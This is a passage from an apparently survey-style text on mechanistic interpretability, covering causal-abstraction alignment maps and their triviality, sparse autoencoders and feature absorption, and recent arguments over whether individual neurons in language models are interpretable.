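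In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this condition is far too easy to meet. Take a program that alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. A rock is never in the same physical state twice, since its atoms keep moving and its temperature drifts. Call its physical states in four successive minutes $p_1$ to $p_4$, and let $f$ send $p_1$ and $p_3$ to A, and $p_2$ and $p_4$ to B. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B as required, and a different $f$ would make it run a different program. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. As Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, the conclusion threatens the view that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind, because if almost everything has every such structure, that view implies that almost everything has a mind.

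Most defenders of that view have answered by restricting the mapping, and *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists twelve authors who did so. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers requires causal relations among the physical states to mirror the formal relations among the program's states. This includes transitions that never took place, because a program determines what would follow from a state C even if it never enters C. The mapping above only covers what the rock did in four minutes. Chalmers also wants a program's state to be divided into components, each with its own physical part.

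The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes a different objection. The integers 1, 2, 3 and so on would also "implement" any program if we paired each integer with one step, but such a mapping is only a list of the program's steps. Someone has to run the program elsewhere to write the list, and the integers contribute nothing to that computation.

### The theorem of Sutter and colleagues

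Causal abstraction seems to meet Chalmers's conditions, because it assigns each variable its own part of the network and uses interventions to test what would have happened under other circumstances. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm can still be read into any network if the translation can be any reversible function.

They call the translation an alignment map. It is a function $\phi$ that re-expresses a layer's activation $h$ as equally many new numbers, $z = \phi(h)$, some of which stand for a variable $X$ of the algorithm. An interchange intervention replaces those numbers with their values on the source input and translates the result back:

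$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(z_X^{\text{source}},\; z_{\text{rest}}^{\text{base}}\big)$$

In distributed alignment search, $\phi$ is essentially a rotation. The theorem allows any $\phi$ that can be reversed. It states that, for any algorithm and any network, there are alignment maps with which every interchange intervention has the effect that the algorithm predicts, provided that five assumptions hold:

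1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all texts and all digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the network give it.
4. The network is big enough to reserve a neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in the right order of layers, and still have one to spare in each layer.
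5. The network solves the task, so its outputs already match the algorithm's.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability one, if we ignore rounding. The assumption fails, however, in the hand-built equality network of the previous section. That network's first hidden layer has the same values whether the first pair is 0, 0 or 1, 1, so no translation could recover the value of $A_1$ from it.

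To see why the theorem holds, suppose a task has 16 possible inputs and the algorithm has one intermediate variable, $X$. Since no two inputs share an activation, we can choose a $\phi$ that gives each input its own label and writes this label into every one of the new numbers. Each number, including the one that stands for $X$, then identifies the whole input. After an interchange intervention, one number carries the source's label and the rest carry the base's. There are $16 \times 15 = 240$ such mixtures of two different labels, and none occurs in a normal run, so we can choose where $\phi^{-1}$ maps them. For each mixture, we work out the algorithm's output, find an activation that makes the network produce the same output, and define $\phi^{-1}$ to map the mixture to that activation. The same construction works for an infinite list of inputs, because there are more real numbers than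 items on any list.

Every intervention now succeeds, but only because we wrote the algorithm's answers into $\phi$. This makes $\phi$ a lookup table, like the list that pairs integers with the steps of a program.

### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

A lookup table doesn't work for inputs outside the table, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn a suitable map from examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on some interventions and tested them on others. They compared three kinds of map: one selected individual neurons, one rotated the activation, and one passed the activation through a reversible neural network of adjustable size.

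A small network with three hidden layers answered over 99% of questions in the equality task correctly. When the map was a rotation, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the two equality variables fell substantially at the third layer. A researcher might conclude that the network no longer used these variables by that layer. When the map was a neural network, the IIA was close to 100% at every layer, which removed the evidence for that conclusion. The most flexible map gave an IIA above 80% even when the network under study had random weights and could not do the task.

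The maps failed on one algorithm, which stores the first object unchanged and leaves all comparisons to the last step. Every kind of map scored about 50% on it, which is chance. The neural map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but on 1.28 million it never exceeded 55%. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but that map can evidently be too complicated to learn.

The language-model experiments used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's only variable records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The team looked for this algorithm in models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with published snapshots from throughout training. With neural maps,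 the IIA reached 100% in untrained models of every size tested. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models after training, although they never learn the task.

In the largest model, which starts to master the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage. The score for rotations rose roughly with the model's accuracy.

These scores came from new sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in training. When the team used different names for training and testing, the neural map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the neural map remained perfect and a rotation did reasonably well.

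The most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. Let $P$, $Q$ and $R$ each record whether two objects are equal. The formulas $(P \wedge Q) \vee (Q \wedge R)$ and $Q \wedge (P \vee R)$, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or", always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the intermediate results of the first formula and another to store those of the second. With rotations, the correct formula scored 100% in both networks at the second layer, where training had placed these results. The wrong formula scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With neural maps, both formulas scored almost 100% in both networks, so the scores no longer distinguished the correct formula from the wrong one.

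### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and its consequence. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation in the class is applied. If the class contains every reversible function, nearly every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

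Geiger, Harding and Icard tolerate this because, in their view, explaining an outcome means knowing what one could change to alter it and what would happen then. Even a contrived translation provides this knowledge. The previous section described a circuit that stores whether the first pair is equal but never uses the result, so the equality circuit seemed to be a false description of it. But a reversible translation turns one circuit into the other. Setting $B_1$ to 0 then corresponds to both fixing the stored value at 0 and rewiring the output so that it checks only whether $A_3$ and $A_4$ differ, which has exactly the predicted effect. One may object that this operation replaces part of the mechanism it is supposed to reveal, and they acknowledge the strong intuition that such a circuit does not really implement the algorithm.

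They trace this intuition to the separate question of whether the claim explains anything. They argue that if we wanted to understand only one fixed network on one fixed set of inputs, it would be hard to ask for more than control over its outputs. In practice, we almost always want to use a small sample of a system's behaviour to predict what it will do in other situations or after further training, and we often cannot define the limits of the task precisely. A good explanation therefore has to suit the person who asks for it, which usually means helping them predict behaviour in new circumstances.

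Suppose a child correctly compares pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child follows the equality circuit, we can predict that the child will also succeed with arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. This prediction relies on the child's mind treating arrows the same way it treats faces. A translation built from the tested inputs alone gives us no reason to expect that. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that how a system implements an algorithm matters for explanation, and that the right restrictions on translations may differ between brains and networks and from task to task.

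The experiment with new names supports their argument, because it distinguished the trained model from the untrained one when the ordinary score could not. But predicting new cases is a weaker test than they suggest. The maps for untrained models also worked on new sentences, as long as the names were familiar. And in the networks with a known algorithm, the wrong formula scored almost 100% on new inputs. Testing a description on new inputs of the same kind is therefore not enough, and a researcher has to decide in advance which kind of change a correct description should still hold under.

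### The case for linear translations

An alternative is to forbid contrived translations from the start. In practice, most researchers allow only linear ones, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search. This restriction is plausible because later layers can read a variable that lies along a straight direction with a single weighted sum, so the network can easily use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard list successful linear analyses of arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment, syntax and other tasks, and they know of no variable that a large pretrained language model has been shown to store nonlinearly. They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as prices in another currency.

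The restriction also gave the right answer in the two networks with known algorithms. This is weaker support than it appears, because training had forced each intermediate result into its own set of neurons, where a linear map was certain to find it. A network trained without that constraint might store intermediate results differently.

Some networks store information nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that encode each symbol in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. A search for straight directions would miss this. Linear maps can also be too permissive. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves. They lean towards the linear view for the Pythia models but admit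 that they cannot justify it formally. They advise using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who study probes faced the same trade-off and never settled how complex a probe may be.

A linear restriction is therefore a sensible default, and a high score with a simple map is better evidence than the same score with a complicated one. But the restriction assumes something about how the network stores information, and the intervention test does not check that assumption.

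### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even under strict limits on the translation, more than one description can fit a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. For example, a network can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible explanation of certain types.

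The team first deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to each of its neurons, and kept the assignments that agreed with the activations. This left 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from just two candidate algorithms, and found 159 ways to match the variables to groups of neurons with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

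As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers could not search a large network exhaustively, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

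Méloux and colleagues reach these totals by counting two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network with redundant parts may really contain both. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so each explanation is tested on few distinct cases. A language model faces far more varied inputs, and nobody knows how many rival explanations would still pass. It is more troubling that two different algorithms passed with perfect scores, because they imply different intermediate steps in the network's computation.

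Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, since many were equally simple. Using one extra neuron is also a poor reason to reject an explanation. The researchers suggest stricter criteria, or several independent ones. They also consider whether the explanation needs to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. They use whichever is more convenient.

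### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If the tests cannot single out one algorithm, it may still be possible to tell whether two networks use the same one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method for detecting equivalence does not require writing the algorithm down.

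Given two networks, it creates variants of each by altering components that do not affect the behaviour in question. A variant should still use the same algorithm as the original. The method then checks whether each network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network, where resemblance means that a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. If the networks use different algorithms, each should nearly always be closer to its own variant. If they use the same one, the comparison should come out either way about equally often. With $s$ as the number of times that a network is closer to its own variant, in $n$ rounds of two comparisons each, the score is

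$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

It is 1 when the comparisons split evenly and 0 when each network is always closer to its own variant.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count duplicates, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely two algorithms were related.

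They then studied how models complete a sentence with the right name. Earlier circuit studies had found one mechanism in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two cross-family pairs scored higher than expected. If this holds up, a researcher could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the findings to one with 2.8 billion.

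The method doesn't require naming an algorithm, but it still has the earlier difficulties. It measures resemblance with linear transformations, so it also assumes linear storage. It also requires knowing which components can change without affecting the behaviour. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this from published circuits, which may not be unique. A high score supports applying an explanation of one network to another, but it cannot show that the explanation was right for the first network.

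Passing an intervention test therefore does not show that a description is the only correct one, since an incompatible description may pass the same test. How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to change a model's answers on prompts like the tested ones can use any description that gives reliable control, even if another would work equally well. But to predict how the model will treat prices in an unfamiliar currency, they also need to know how much freedom the translation had and whether the description has held up on inputs in other currencies.

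## Should descriptions be built from neurons or from learned features?

Distributed alignment search looks for a variable that a researcher has already named. To describe what a network computes without naming the variables in advance, researchers need units that they can list, inspect and label one by one. These units can be neurons, which are already part of the network, or learned features, which researchers find by training a second network. Much of the field moved from neurons to features around 2023, but in late 2026 several teams argued that it had abandoned neurons too soon.

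### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers in the 2010s found many neurons that matched recognisable concepts and many that didn't. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons with several seemingly unrelated roles polysemantic. Almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer had an easily described role. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

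The leading explanation was superposition. A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have many more that are nearly perpendicular. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, a network can represent each concept with its own direction, even though the directions overlap and interfere somewhat with each other.

The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example of two neurons that represent five concepts. We can represent the concepts as five unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. To check for a concept, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that concept's vector.

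| Concepts present | Reading at 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0° and 144° | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the network reads the first row correctly. In the second row, it wrongly detects the concept at 72° and misses the two that are present. Superposition therefore works only if concepts rarely occur together. It would also make single neurons nearly useless for description, because each of the two neurons responds to at least four of the five concepts, and concepts that share a neuron may be unrelated.

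However, a network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition also requires the network to store more concepts than it has neurons. In the earlier example of two bits stored along tilted axes, both neurons respond to both bits, but there is no superposition because there are as many neurons as bits.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

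If only a few concepts are present at a time, it may be possible to recover their directions from a large collection of activations. This is what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts. Its first half, the encoder, converts an activation $x$ into a long list $f$ of feature strengths. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the encoder computes

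$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Training sets the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the two vectors $b$. The function $g$ is traditionally the ReLU, so a feature is either inactive or active with some positive strength. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions $d_i$, one for each feature:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

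In the original version of the method, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the real activation. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could spread each activation over thousands of features, and no single feature would need to correspond to anything. Directions must have a fixed length, usually one, because otherwise tiny strengths and very long directions could give the same reconstruction with almost no penalty. Later designs often drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the strongest features.

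The researcher chooses the number of features, or dictionary size, before training the autoencoder. For Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues used published autoencoders with 32,768 features, eight times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. A larger dictionary usually reconstructs activations more accurately, but its features also differ from those in a smaller one.

### Feature splitting and absorption

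Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders of several sizes on the one-layer model mentioned above. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a code that writes data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, an example of feature splitting. One responded to letters in base64 strings, another to digits, and the third to strings that encoded ordinary text. The larger dictionary gives a more detailed description, and none of the features is wrong, but whether a single base64 feature exists depends on the dictionary size that the researcher chose.

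Feature absorption is a more serious problem. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a feature that seemed to mark words starting with S but stayed inactive on "short". A more specific feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included information about the first letter.

The autoencoder's training objective encourages such exceptions, because it penalizes the total strength of the active features, multiplied by $\lambda$. Suppose that the model represents "short" as $x = s + t$, where $s$ means "starts with S", $t$ means "the word short", and the two are perpendicular directions of length one. Two separate features, each with strength 1, rebuild $x$ perfectly with a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing along $s + t$ also rebuilds it perfectly, with strength $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Merging the two lowers the penalty, so the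 general "starts with S" feature stops activating on "short". Anyone who used that feature to find words starting with S would miss "short" without any warning.

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to prevent this. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced them for language models in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The dictionary contains several smaller dictionaries, such as the first 2,000 features, the first 8,000 and all 32,000, and each of these has to rebuild the activation by itself. With $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ as the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the error term becomes

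$$\sum_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

The smallest dictionary is too small to include a feature for the word "short", so its reconstruction can include the first letter only if the "starts with S" feature is active on that word. The design reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse. It also provides several levels of detail in one dictionary, although the researcher still decides where each level ends.

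In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a set of features that was unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into other features). They first moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so the first autoencoder's features weren't atomic either. They recommended choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

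There may be no correct size for an autoencoder. Some of a network's circuits could respond to Einstein in particular, and others to scientists in general. The network can use both the Einstein direction and the scientist direction at once, but an autoencoder has to write the activation as a single sum of features. A sum that included Einstein along with all of Einstein's attributes would count the same content twice.

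### What a model loses when reconstructions replace its activations

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact. To find out how much the error matters, researchers put $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ while the model runs and measure the loss, the average penalty for its next-token predictions. They often convert the result into a percentage called "loss recovered":

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

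Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activation to zero. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, the autoencoder raises it to 2.3, and zeroing raises it to 12. The score is then 97%. Almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure, because zeroing the residual stream at one layer destroys nearly everything the model has computed up to that point.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed asking instead how much training the damage undoes. Loss falls more and more slowly as developers spend more computing power, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. In the scaling curve that DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model in 2022, loss is roughly

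$$L = 1.69 + k\,C^{-0.154}$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training and no amount of training removes the 1.69. In the example, the removable part of the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.61. According to the curve, a model that bad would have needed only about an eightieth of the computing power.

Bushnaq estimated that inserting even one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) reported a similar loss for GPT-4, which performed like a model trained with about a tenth of its compute when an autoencoder with 16 million features was inserted. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied to Bushnaq that the right scaling curve for a given model is hard to determine, so such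 conversions are rough. These results are evidence against treating a list of features as a nearly complete account of an activation, though features may still be useful to someone who needs only the concepts that the autoencoder captures. The part that the autoencoder misses remains as an error term that nobody can interpret, and a description that spans several layers needs several autoencoders, each with its own error.

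### Circuits built from neurons

Neurons are the network's own units, so using them leaves no reconstruction error. The main argument against them was that a behaviour seemed to involve far too many neurons to list. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. The model should give "have" a higher probability than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and the reverse after "The secretary near the cars".

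They used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each unit contributed to the preference for the correct verb, and kept the units with the highest estimates. On 40 new pairs, they set all other units to their average values and checked how much of the preference survived. With $m$ as the average difference between the scores of the two verbs, the faithfulness of a circuit is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{everything averaged})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything averaged})}$$

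A perfect circuit scores 1. A second test averaged out the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, which should give a score of 0.

Two changes made neurons competitive with features. The first was to use the neurons' activations directly. A feed-forward layer multiplies these activations by a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the numbers after this multiplication, each of which mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. When Arora and colleagues used the activations from before the multiplication, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the layer's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a significance that the mixed numbers lack.

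The second change was a better estimate of importance. A common method, integrated gradients, moves a unit in small steps from its value on one input to its value on the other and measures the effect at each step. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for the current input, so a single backward pass gives each unit's contribution. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, and neuron circuits were as small as those made of autoencoder features.

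Subject-verb agreement is a simple grammatical pattern, so this result doesn't guarantee that harder tasks have small circuits. A small circuit can also consist of neurons that nobody understands. The studies of October and November 2026 measured this second problem in three ways.

### One main job per pole

In Llama, Qwen and most other recent language models, a neuron takes two readings of the residual stream $x$ and multiplies them:

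$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

The first reading works as a gate, because SiLU is close to 0 when its input is strongly negative and leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. The second reading can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A neuron can therefore push the stream along $w$ or in the opposite direction, and the two signs of $a$ are called its poles.

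Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts each neuron's poles separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles separately explains part of the contrast with older results, because a neuron with one clear job for each sign would look polysemantic to someone who considered it as a whole.

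The rest of his case concerns the older evidence. He retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several specific ones. If a shortage of neurons led to superposition, those neurons should have combined unrelated things instead. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the famous cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

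Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends what it detects step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Observations of the neuron over training are good evidence for this history. Without them, the idea is hard to refute, because a person who looks for a link between two things can usually find one.

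He acknowledges how much the percentages depend on judgement. They change with what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. They also change with how weak an activation is counted. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the scores a rough guide.

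Chris Potts of Stanford University, however, considers the essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict the 90%, because labelling every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This result doesn't settle the question for modern language models, because Cammarata attributes the disorder in old vision networks to their architecture.

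### Removing weak activations and grouping the rest

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small blocks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and one shared expert processes every token.

Their first experiment tested whether weak activations matter. For every token and layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. If removing weak activations barely affects a model, then a description of what a neuron does when it fires strongly covers most of its influence, even though the neuron also responds weakly to many other things. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations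 above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

The second part compared circuits instead of judging whether two texts are about the same thing. For each neuron, the team traced which earlier neurons made it fire and how later neurons used its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Two quite different texts can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effect far outweighed that of the others. A few were truly polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado, discussed in the appendix, that had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team also had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons and tested how well these predicted when the neurons would fire.

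Modes are less subjective than topics, but any grouping method needs a rule for how similar two members of a group must be, and a looser rule gives fewer modes. The sparsity result has the same weakness that Bushnaq identified for autoencoders. For a model with a loss of 2.0, a 2.9% rise is 0.058, which on the Chinchilla curve is equivalent to losing about two thirds of the training compute. The true equivalent for Qwen may be quite different, but 2.9% is not obviously small. Neurons still have an advantage because their weak activations remain in the model, where a researcher can examine them, whereas an autoencoder's error has no parts to examine.

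### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) starts from what a neuron does to the output, whereas older studies mostly examined which inputs make it fire. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so its effect can be consistent even if its causes are not. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes the token "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't include the name.

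They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read output vectors. A Jacobian is a table showing how a small change in each number at one point in a model would change each number at a later point. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to produce one map per layer from directions in the residual stream to words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy values to the average, and they have published a version that filters most of these out.

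Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. But facts do seem to be spread across neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

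The 1% figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%. A neuron that adds "John" for two unrelated reasons passes this test. Someone who wants to know what pushed the model towards an answer can rely on what the neuron adds, but it can't be used to detect discussions of hacking, because it would also fire on the Gospels. The three studies measure different things, but they agree that modern neurons are much less arbitrary than the older evidence suggested.

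### Do larger models need fewer neurons?

The most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, tests only the sparsity claim. It allowed the loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons per token a model needed to stay within that limit, whereas the earlier experiment fixed the number of neurons to keep. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters.

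Within each family of models without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed far more neurons.

| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
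| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A description that lists 286,000 neurons for one token is long, even if each neuron is clear. The 200 neurons that were enough for subject-verb agreement account only for the contrast between two verb forms, while the 286,000 preserve everything the model predicts about the next token. Neurons may therefore suit questions about one behaviour and still offer no way to summarise a whole model.

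inneratom-ai also questions the figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The rule that removed 92.2% of activations applied only to the experts that the router had chosen and left the shared expert alone. Counting the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, more than twice the 7.8% in the original result. Ranking all the neurons together instead brought the requirement down to 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If an expert receives only similar tokens, its neurons can hardly respond to anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent specialisation came from the sorting. This may not apply to the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity,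 but nobody had yet run the check there. A study to test the 90% estimate directly is planned but had not appeared by the end of November 2026.

All these results come from models with public weights. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the same methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures. testingthewaters also points out that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. An audit based on ordinary text can't show that a neuron will keep its usual function in such situations.

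### Where there are no neurons

Even if every neuron had one clear role, describing them would cover only part of a transformer, because neurons exist only in the feed-forward layers. The residual stream has no comparable units, since no nonlinear function acts on its numbers one at a time. Distributed alignment search, steering and many autoencoders operate on the residual stream.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the feed-forward (MLP) layers. Linsefors argues that overlapping concepts everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, has about 150 neurons for every number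 in its residual stream. Linsefors also cites results from a method that splits a model's weights into parts, which found fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons. If this view is right, the evidence for readable neurons and the case for learned features concern different places in the network.

Not everyone has accepted even the first half of this. In August 2026, shortly before Cammarata's essay, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still started from the premise that neurons are polysemantic and that learned features are one remedy. It also described a problem that remains even with perfect features. Because features communicate through the narrow residual stream, the weights can imply strong connections between features that never interact in practice. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused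 across millions of tokens. Neurons in different layers communicate through the same stream, so someone who knew what every neuron does still couldn't tell from the weights alone which neurons work together.

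## How are single components described in words?

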